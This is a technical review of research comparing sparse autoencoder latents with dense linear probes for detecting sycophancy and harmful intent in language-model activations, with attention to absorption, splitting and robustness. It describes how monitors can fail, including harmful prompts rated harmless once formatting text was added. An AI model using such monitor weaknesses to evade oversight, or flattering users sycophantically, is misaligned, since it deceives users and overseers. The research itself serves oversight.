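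Another way to combine the tools keeps the dense direction but uses the dictionary to clean it, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. An activation equals its reconstruction plus an error. The ordinary difference-in-means direction is therefore

Σ_i Δ_i d_i + Δ_error

where Δ_i is the difference in a latent's average activity between the two classes, and Δ_error is the difference in the average error. Zhao and colleagues keep only the latents with the largest absolute differences in the sum, and leave the error term as it is. The labels thus choose the latents, but the direction also retains information that the dictionary failed to capture.

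They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts for each behaviour, keeping between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072 latents. The success rate is how much steering increased the share of replies that went the intended way. For sycophancy, the ordinary difference in means had a success rate of 16%, and the cleaned versions had 20% to 26%. A linear probe's direction also had a success rate of 16% before cleaning, and 16% to 20% after.

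No cleaned direction did worse on sycophancy, but the largest gain was only five prompts, each of which counts for two percentage points. Cleaning did hurt on another behaviour, AI coordination, where it reduced the success rate of the probe direction from 24% to between 4% and 12%. The experiment has the right baseline, since it applies the same method with and without the dictionary. As with the other steering results, a higher score does not show whether the direction distinguishes a user who is right from one who is wrong.

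### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have trained both dense and SAE probes on all four cells of the grid. Vennemeyer and colleagues cover all four cells but use only dense directions. Wu and Wei compare two kinds of dense probe on replies that always agree. Bajwa and Poesio come closest. They use dense probes and a data set that includes genuine agreement, and they name SAE latents as a next step.

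That next step would take little new work. Bajwa and Poesio detected sycophancy best at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Bohacek and colleagues used a public dictionary for the same layer. The labelled data are also public.

Averaging over tokens could easily spoil the comparison. The hypocrisy gap averages latents over a whole explanation, but the replies in Vennemeyer and colleagues' data follow a template and differ mainly in the last word. On these data, Bajwa and Poesio got their best results from the last token and their worst from averaging over the reply, because averaging dilutes the signal from that word. An SAE probe that averaged over the reply could therefore lose to a dense probe at the last token for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

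## Whether the dictionary contains the distinction: splitting, absorption and missing features

The SAE probe could do worse even in a fair comparison on all four cells, because it can only use latents that the dictionary has. If the dictionary has no latent for agreement, or has one that doesn't activate on some topics, cleaner labels won't fix that.

### Splitting and rare concepts

A concept with a single latent in a small dictionary often has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the same region of the smallest one. But many of the extra latents represent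 finer versions of old concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

Splitting does little harm if the parts are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a probe can use both. Splitting is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a single latent. Suppose a dictionary has no general latent for agreement, only five equally common ones that each cover a different topic. Each would detect a fifth of the agreements and so separate agreements from disagreements with an AUROC of only 0.6, although all five together would separate them perfectly.

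Some concepts have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They ran the model on a prompt naming each concept, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description picked out that concept in particular.

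Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of having a latent if it occurred once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working latents in the dictionary. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have an even chance of getting one.

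The public dictionary that Bohacek and colleagues used for sycophancy has 65,536 latents. If the same rule held there, a concept would have to occur about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of a latent. The rule may not carry over well, since Templeton and colleagues counted single-word names, and people can agree with a falsehood in any words. But agreement with a falsehood can't be more common than agreement, or than falsehood, so a dictionary is more likely to have latents for the two parts than for the combination. The sparsity penalty favors a latent for the combination, as in the earlier example where one latent for a combination incurred a smaller penalty than two for its parts, but such a latent reduces the total penalty only slightly if the combination rarely occurs. This is a reason to prefer an SAE probe that combines several latents over a search for one sycophancy latent.

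A dictionary may also retain the information about a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

### Absorption

A latent can also seem to track a concept but fail to fire on some examples of it. Chanin and colleagues discovered one cause, which they named feature absorption, while studying how models represent spelling. Spelling suits this test because anyone can check a word's first letter.

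"A is for Absorption" tested whether sparse autoencoder latents could detect a word's first letter as well as supervised probes. Gemma-2-2B received a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, the paper fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations at the word itself, then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and tested how well it detected the letter. None of the dictionaries had latents that did as well as the probes.

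Latent 6510, in a dictionary for layer 3, seemed to respond to words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on the words that activate it, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as latent 6510 usually does.

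Switching off latent 1085, the latent for "short", sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component had been removed from its direction. The model was therefore using information about the letter S that was contained in the "short" latent.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first identify all the latents into which a letter has split. They add latents to a probe one at a time and count each one that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) They then take the words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are inactive, and switch off the active latents to see which affects spelling most. A word counts as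 a case of absorption if one latent clearly has a larger effect than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

This measure is conservative because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token, so switching off a latent at the original word has no effect.

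Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Adjusting sparsity doesn't remove the problem, because latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few were active, and the reverse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues later applied the same test to BatchTopK, a widely used type of dictionary that keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens. With an average of 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate was 0.49.

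### Why training favours gaps

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, g (general) and s (specific). Both are present on the word "short", so the activation is g + s. As in the earlier example with agreement and correctness, two separate latents and a single merged latent reconstruct the activation equally well, but the summed activity is 2 for the separate latents and only √2, or about 1.41, for the merged one. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the merged latent.

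There is no halfway point at which this pressure runs out. If the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This total falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the total falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged latent's direction be longer than 1 without penalty. The √2 figure requires directions of length 1, or a penalty that accounts for their length, as in the objective of Templeton and colleagues.

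Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent for agreeing with false claims, and the model also has a more specific feature for agreeing with false medical claims, which make up 20% of the cases.

| Case | Share | Separate latents: general, medical | Summed activity | With absorption: general, medical | Summed activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false non-medical claim | 80% | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
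| Agrees with a false medical claim | 20% | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average | | | 1.20 | | 1.08 |

Absorption reduces the average penalty by about 10%, but the general latent misses 20% of the cases it appears to cover. If it never responds to anything else, its overall AUROC is still 0.9, but its AUROC on medical claims alone is 0.5, no better than guessing.

A dense probe wouldn't have this gap. The activation for a false medical claim is still g + s, so a probe along g scores it as high as any other case. An SAE probe could close the gap by also using the medical latent, but only if its labelled data included medical claims, since the labels would otherwise provide no evidence for giving that latent any weight.

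People reading a latent's top examples would be unlikely to notice where it should have been active but wasn't, because those examples, such as the flattering dialogue for the praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, are all texts that strongly activate it.

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, so applying their results here is an inference, and absorption could be milder for sycophancy. Full absorption requires the specific feature to occur only when the general one does. The word "short" always starts with S, but most medical text doesn't involve agreeing with falsehoods, so an ordinary medical latent couldn't absorb the general direction without causing errors elsewhere. The model would need a feature specifically for agreeing with false medical claims, and it may not have one.

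The match doesn't have to be perfect, though. In a simulation where the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the general latent's activity fell from 1.00 when the general feature was present alone to 0.67 when both were present. In another, the specific feature never occurred without the general one, but the strength of the general one varied. The general latent's activity was 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and zero when the general one was at three-quarters strength. A detector with a fixed threshold could miss all of these cases.

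Measuring absorption in a sycophancy latent should be feasible. Chanin and colleagues describe a variant of their test that needs no switching off, so it also works in later layers, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement separate. For each active latent, it computes the share of the dense probe's score that the latent accounts for:

share = (f_i d_i · w) / (x · w)

Here x is the activation, w is the probe's direction, and f_i and d_i are the latent's activity and direction. A researcher could fit w on all four cells of the grid, collect the sycophantic replies that the probe detects but the latent misses, and check whether another latent accounts for most of the probe's score on each reply. It would be absorption if those other latents were topic-specific.

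### Matryoshka dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Their main dictionary has 65,536 latents, with nested dictionaries made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The training objective adds up the errors of all five:

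Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖², where x̂_m = b_dec + Σ_{i ≤ m} f_i(x) d_i

A latent has the same activation in every sum that includes it, so it can't be active for the small dictionary and inactive for the large one. In the medical example, suppose the general latent is in the smallest dictionary and the medical latent is not. If the general latent is active on a false medical claim, the small dictionary reconstructs g but not s, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs neither, for a squared error of 2. This increase in error can outweigh the benefit of greater sparsity.

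Bussmann and colleagues trained both types of dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the same data. The results below are for 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

Matryoshka dictionaries were also better at isolating concepts. Switching off gender latents to correct a biased profession classifier, as in the case described earlier, restored more of its accuracy with Matryoshka latents than with any other type. Matryoshka dictionaries also held steady or improved on almost all measures as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other types often got worse.

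That is a large gain for a small loss in reconstruction, but the gain may be smaller for sycophancy. Nesting protects a general latent only from specific latents that are added later, in a larger dictionary. First letters are among the most common properties of words, so their latents should be among the first 2,048. Agreement with a false claim is much rarer, so its latent might end up in the last and largest group with the specific latents that could absorb it, and the objective wouldn't protect it from them. We therefore can't infer the absorption rate for a rare behaviour from the rate of 0.05 for first letters.

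More training data doesn't seem to fix absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several types of dictionary on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Absorption did not fall systematically with more data, and dictionaries trained on fewer tokens often did better than the one trained on all 500 million.

### Tests with known answers

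Researchers can't directly measure what share of a language model's true features a dictionary has found, because nobody has a list of those features. They can measure it with artificial activations, which they build by adding up directions they chose.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of dictionary, giving each 3,200 latents and the right number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

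When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active on every example, recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK autoencoders recovered three. In a more realistic version, the most common features were thousands of times as frequent as the rarest. TopK then recovered 43%, and the other three types, including Matryoshka, recovered between 7% and 9%. Although all four types found almost only the most common features, they each explained about 71% of the variance, which is more than the 65% minimum that Templeton and colleagues report for Claude.

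TopK's near-perfect score shows that the first task, which the other types failed, was solvable. The results of the second version agree with those for chemical elements and London boroughs. Together, these results suggest that a good reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has a latent for something as uncommon as sycophantic agreement.

Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare fully trained dictionaries with ones in which one part was kept at its random starting values. One task was to detect concepts such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story using the one or five most relevant latents. The table shows the accuracy for BatchTopK dictionaries, where guessing would score 0.50.

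| Dictionary | Layer 12: one latent | Layer 12: five latents | Layer 19: one latent | Layer 19: five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Decoder kept close to random | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison between a dictionary with random decoder directions and a trained encoder, which scored 0.69, and a fully trained one, which scored 0.72. That gap is within the noise, and it is the smallest in the table. Because the encoder determines when a latent is active, the dictionary with a random encoder is the more relevant baseline for detection. Full training beat that baseline by about 0.08 in both layers with one latent. Across all the models and types of dictionary, full training was significantly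 better in 21 of 30 comparisons on this task. Training therefore helps, though less than one might hope. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves.

They attribute the high baselines to chance, since a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will have some that track almost any concept. The same could happen in a search for sycophancy. A researcher who picks the best of 65,536 latents and reports an AUROC of 0.8 should also report the best AUROC from a dictionary with a random encoder.

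Readable descriptions don't guarantee that a dictionary contains the distinction either. A language model wrote descriptions of 200 latents from each dictionary, and a second model used them to predict which texts would activate each latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed close to random. One latent from the partly random dictionaries was described as being about words for kindness and people's good qualities, so someone looking for a praise latent might well have chosen it.

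### Probes and dictionaries on the same artificial data

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a second artificial benchmark, includes supervised probes, so it is more relevant to the choice between the two tools. It builds activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

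They matched each latent to the feature closest to it in direction and scored the latent as a detector of that feature. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, fitted to the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.97. For comparison, a latent that has no false positives but misses 20% of its cases, like the one in the medical example, has an F1 of 0.89.

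This comparison gives both methods easier conditions than a study of sycophancy would. Each latent is scored on whichever feature it fits best, but a researcher studying sycophancy has already chosen the feature. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent to themselves, and the score of 0.88 doesn't count those as failures. The probes had perfect labels for every feature. Nobody has such labels for sycophancy, where the training data may leave out whole cells of the grid. The benchmark therefore supports the view that probes trained on good labels outperform a dictionary, but it doesn't test confounded labels.

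Matryoshka dictionaries performed best here but did poorly in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. A likely reason is that the features in that test were independent, so there were no general and specific features for the nesting to keep apart. Results on artificial data depend on choices such as this, and the right choices for a language model are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it is unknown how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, and how far they form hierarchies.

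They argue that their benchmark is easier than a real model because every feature is a straight direction by construction, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work elsewhere. That holds only if the artificial data aren't harder in some other way, such as having more features per dimension than a language model. Success on the benchmark may not carry over to real models either. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

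Experiments on artificial data can show that a training method tends to miss rare features, and why, but not whether Gemma or Llama has a feature for giving way to a user, how common that feature is, or whether it is a single direction.

### Whether a second dictionary would have the same latents

If a latent corresponds to something in the model, retraining the dictionary from a different random start should reproduce it, but often it doesn't. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two dictionaries trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents.

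More training data makes latents more consistent between runs, though it doesn't help with absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller training runs on Gemma-2-2B with one that used 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the latents had a close one-to-one match in the full run, and with 50 million tokens, 29% did. Yet the small dictionaries did about as well as the full one at reconstruction and at detecting concepts with a single latent, so dictionaries with mostly different latents can perform similarly. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data leads to the same latents only under certain conditions, one of which is that a single set of latents fits the data best. If several sets fit equally well, more data can't determine which one training finds.

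Delisle and Tan identified one case in which many sets of latents do fit equally well. In some models, a few enormous values make activations vary almost entirely along one direction. Many groups of latents can add up to that direction, and the group differs between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the affected models, removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

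Most of the sycophancy work on dictionaries has used Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which are less affected. The match rate for the top 50 latents was 87% in Gemma-2-2B, 92% in Gemma-2-9B and 56% in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers also usually choose sycophancy latents by comparing labelled examples, not by how important the latents are to the model's predictions, so they may avoid the worst cases. But even with the fix, the match rate across whole dictionaries was between 44% and 68%, so many latents still depended on the random start.

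A sycophancy latent could be specific to one training run of the dictionary. Sun and colleagues' addressivity latents ranked first again when they reworded their prompts, but they searched the same dictionaries each time. Repeating the search in a dictionary trained from another random start would show whether the latent depends on the training run. Using several latents may also help. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that changed from run to run fell into groups, and each group covered much the same set of directions every time. An SAE probe that uses a whole group could therefore give stable scores even though the individual latents, which people are supposed to interpret, change with every run.

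## Which method holds up when the data change

A sycophancy detector has to work on conversations unlike the labelled examples it was trained on. An SAE probe that uses a few latents is less able than a dense probe to learn accidental patterns in its training data. If its latents match concepts the model uses, it should also keep working when the wording, language or format changes. Many researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do slightly worse than dense probes on familiar data but better on new data.

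Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind shared this expectation when they tested it. They distinguish noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern specific to the training examples that disappears even in new examples of the same kind. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data but not in other data, while true signal holds in both. More training data removes noise but not spurious correlations, which only an out-of-distribution test can expose.

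The main studies of this question used harmful requests, grammar, news headlines and many other subjects, but none tested sycophancy, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

The first results were encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts on subjects related to biological weapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included several other synthetic sets and one written by people.

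A prompt has many tokens, so the researchers needed one number per latent for the whole prompt. They tried the latent's activity at the last token and its highest activity anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). With max-pooling, classifiers on latents did about as well as classifiers on raw activations, or slightly better, on the synthetic datasets, in both a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. On the human-written prompts, classifiers on raw activations did slightly better in Claude.

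The best evidence for SAE probes came from a test set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64. On this set, the classifier trained on SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the one trained on raw activations, a wider gap than on the original test set. The SAE classifier also still labeled a question about pneumonia as harmless when its spelling was heavily abbreviated, while the raw-activation classifier changed its answer.

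However, the researchers had trained this dictionary on text with a large share of biology, so it was already adapted to the task, and a general-purpose dictionary might not do as well. The human-written prompts also differed from the synthetic training data, and raw activations did better on them. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

The same study shows that a readable classifier can still learn a spurious correlation. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. The researchers added three pieces of formatting text, one at a time, to each of 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless.

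Using latents made the mistake easy to find but did not prevent it. The misleading phrases that the researchers found by inspecting raw activations fooled the classifiers far less often than those they found using latents.

Removing the formatting latent and retraining made the classifier worse on most of the synthetic test sets, because several of them contained the same correlation. It made little difference on the human-written set. A researcher with only synthetic test data might have concluded that the latent was useful and kept it.

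### A hundred and thirteen data sets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether such results hold more widely. The tasks include determining whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

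They compared SAE probes with five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, the same regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probe was bound to win somewhere by luck. To allow for this, they used a test they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow that a practitioner could choose:

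1. Train the five baselines, choose the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the set of candidates and choose again in the same way.
3. Compare the two test results.

This procedure measures how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may score best on the validation data by chance and then do worse on the test data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

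That was no surprise, because a dense probe trained on plenty of clean data leaves little room for improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested harder conditions, where the latents were more likely to show an advantage.

| Condition | What changed | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
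| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 300 test examples of a different kind for each of eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared two methods fixed in advance. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of the four conditions. The scarce-data result counts especially against them, because a limited choice of latents should help most when data are scarce. SAE probes did better on some individual tasks, but the validation data did not reliably identify those tasks beforehand.

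The researchers tested the prediction about generalisation directly, using shifted data. They changed the language in three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three, and used existing harder versions of two. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe.

In one language task, the classifier had to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tested the phrase alone in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but did not indicate that the latent might fail in other languages.

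The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the losses on shifted data. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the eight most important latents and another rank them by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, which was about politicians, the paper reports an increase of 0.077, but its explanation, that the task needs all eight latents, makes sense only if the AUROC fell. Either way, the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant latents that stopped responding, which more careful selection would not fix.

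Whether latents still work when the language changes probably depends on the concept and the dictionary. This may explain why the living-room result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, where latents worked better than raw activations on translated text. A specific phrase is easier to tie to one language than a broad subject such as dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's classifier could also draw on many latents, from a dictionary trained with extra text on the subject.

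### How the baseline changes the result

Part of the disagreement with Anthropic concerns how to combine information from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly read activations at the last token. When they let SAE probes use max-pooling across tokens, the share of tasks those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

Max-pooling works well for latents because each one is supposed to stand for something, so its highest activity says whether that thing appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of the residual stream usually has no such meaning, and its maximum is not very informative. A fairer dense baseline would learn which tokens to read. The researchers built one with two learned vectors, q and v:

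score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The attention-pooled probe uses a vector v to score the activation x_t at each token t, and q to set how much each token's score counts. Adding this probe to the last-token methods lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

These percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper reports 60 tasks for the pooling experiment. With so few wins, the exact rates are uncertain. More than half of the apparent advantage came from reading the whole text, which a dense probe can also do.

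Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related data. This result also calls for caution because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, the SAE probes used many tokens while the baselines used only one.

### The latent that corrected the labels

One latent that responded to ungrammatical text did well on a well-known set of sentences that linguistics publications label as grammatical or ungrammatical, with an AUROC of 0.76. When the researchers read the sentences where its output didn't match the labels, many of the labels looked wrong.

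To check this, they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the votes. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent did best, an SAE probe with 128 latents came second, and logistic regression did much worse.

One would hope for this result from a method with little room to learn labellers' mistakes. But the three classifiers had about the same accuracy across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a gain of 30 points on those sentences offsets a loss of 10 points on the rest. The latent followed the labels less closely, whether or not they were correct.

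The result also differs from that of the experiment with randomly flipped labels, where SAE probes had no advantage. Random errors largely cancel out in a dense probe, but when people repeatedly misjudge the same kind of sentence, the probe can learn their mistake. That could matter for sycophancy, where labels often come from a judge model that makes consistent errors, such as treating any friendly reply as sycophantic. A latent chosen with those labels might avoid the judge's bias, but only if the dictionary had a suitable latent and the bias did not affect which one the researcher chose.

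### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a closer study of one safety task, detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop a model from refusing. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count, so a classifier that only recognised alarming words would fail.

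The training set had 4,046 examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that did not appear in training. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new data.

SAE probes did worse, in ways that depended on their size. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and also did well on fresh examples of the same kind. Five latents were enough to close most of the gap to the dense probe. But on the new data, the 20-latent probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe did, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

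The researchers suspected that their dictionaries were at fault because the training text had not included the chat model's replies. They tried fine-tuning the existing dictionaries on chat data and training new ones from scratch, and each approach closed roughly half the gap. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the dictionary's data.

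The dense probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE probe to beat it. This test showed no advantage for SAE latents, though a harder task might have.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE probe can fail because it uses too few latents or because the dictionary never captured the relevant information. To distinguish these causes, Smith and colleagues fitted a dense probe to the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This probe has no limit on the number of latents, so if it does worse than a probe on x, the dictionary must have lost or distorted useful information. The table shows how much worse it did.

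| Dictionary | Training data | New examples of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss from using the reconstruction was negligible on familiar data but 16 to 27 times as large on out-of-distribution data. The reconstruction evidently kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but dropped some that would have helped with unfamiliar ones. A sparse autoencoder can therefore appear to preserve a distinction when tested only on familiar data, even if it has lost information needed to generalise.

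Anthropic's experiments also suggest that useful information remains in the reconstruction error x − x̂. Where latents alone did worse than raw activations, adding the error closed the gap. A classifier that used only the error did about as well as one that used latents or raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their sparsity penalty makes latents less active than they should be, which leaves a faint copy of every feature in the error. If so, the error need not contain any concepts that the dictionary missed.

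### Why a small probe can be less robust

Lost information is one possible reason for the result. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary may represent the relevant concepts imprecisely, and that it may have latents for spurious patterns that are as good as those for the true signal. They think several of these reasons apply.

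Splitting a concept across several latents undermines the original argument for small probes. Suppose a dictionary has no general latent for sycophantic agreement, only ten latents that each cover a different tenth of the cases. Suppose also that 40% of the sycophantic training examples contain a compliment, none of the other examples do, and the dictionary has one latent for compliments. That latent has an AUROC of 0.70, while each of the ten relevant latents has only 0.55. A researcher who keeps the single best latent will choose the one for compliments, which will be useless on new data without compliments.

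All ten relevant latents together would separate the classes perfectly, with or without compliments, and a dense probe can also combine their directions. Limiting a probe to a few latents therefore favours whatever pattern the dictionary represents with few latents. A small probe should be robust if that pattern is the true signal, but it can be worse than a large one if the pattern is spurious.

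Smith and colleagues write that they are now unsure whether even an ideal dictionary should beat dense probes on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. These doubts make poor probing results weaker evidence against dictionaries in general, but they also remove much of the reason to expect an SAE probe to detect sycophancy better than a dense probe.

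### Monitoring GPT-4o

OpenAI's results were more favourable to dictionaries. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 latents. Their tasks were to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They compared three kinds of probe:

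- a dense probe at the last token of the text;
- an SAE probe on about 1,000 max-pooled latents;
- a "prompted" probe, which adds a question such as whether the text contains violence and then reads the activation just before the model answers.

On test data of the same kind as the training data, the SAE probe generally beat the plain dense probe. The exception was sentiment with few training examples, where max-pooling seems to have added noise because the last token already held most of the information. The prompted probe was best with few labels, but the SAE probe caught up as the number of labels grew. The comparison didn't include an attention-pooled dense probe, so these results don't show how much of the SAE probe's advantage came from the dictionary and how much from reading every token.

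Tillman and Mossing also tested four cases in which the data changed: for both harassment and violence, they switched from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. They measured how well each probe did on the new data for a given level of performance on familiar data. By this measure, compared with the plain dense probe, the SAE probe did worse in two of the four cases and the prompted probe did at least as well in all four.

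This measures how well each probe's performance carries over to new data. It doesn't show which probe is best there, because an SAE probe that starts well ahead can lose more than a dense probe and still perform as well. Even so, the SAE probes transferred poorly from English to other languages, which agrees with the living-room example but not with Anthropic's translation result.

The task on factual questions comes closest to testing truthfulness. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that GPT-4o got right all five times or wrong all five times. With enough training data, every kind of probe was much better at detecting wrong answers than asking the model whether the answer was correct.

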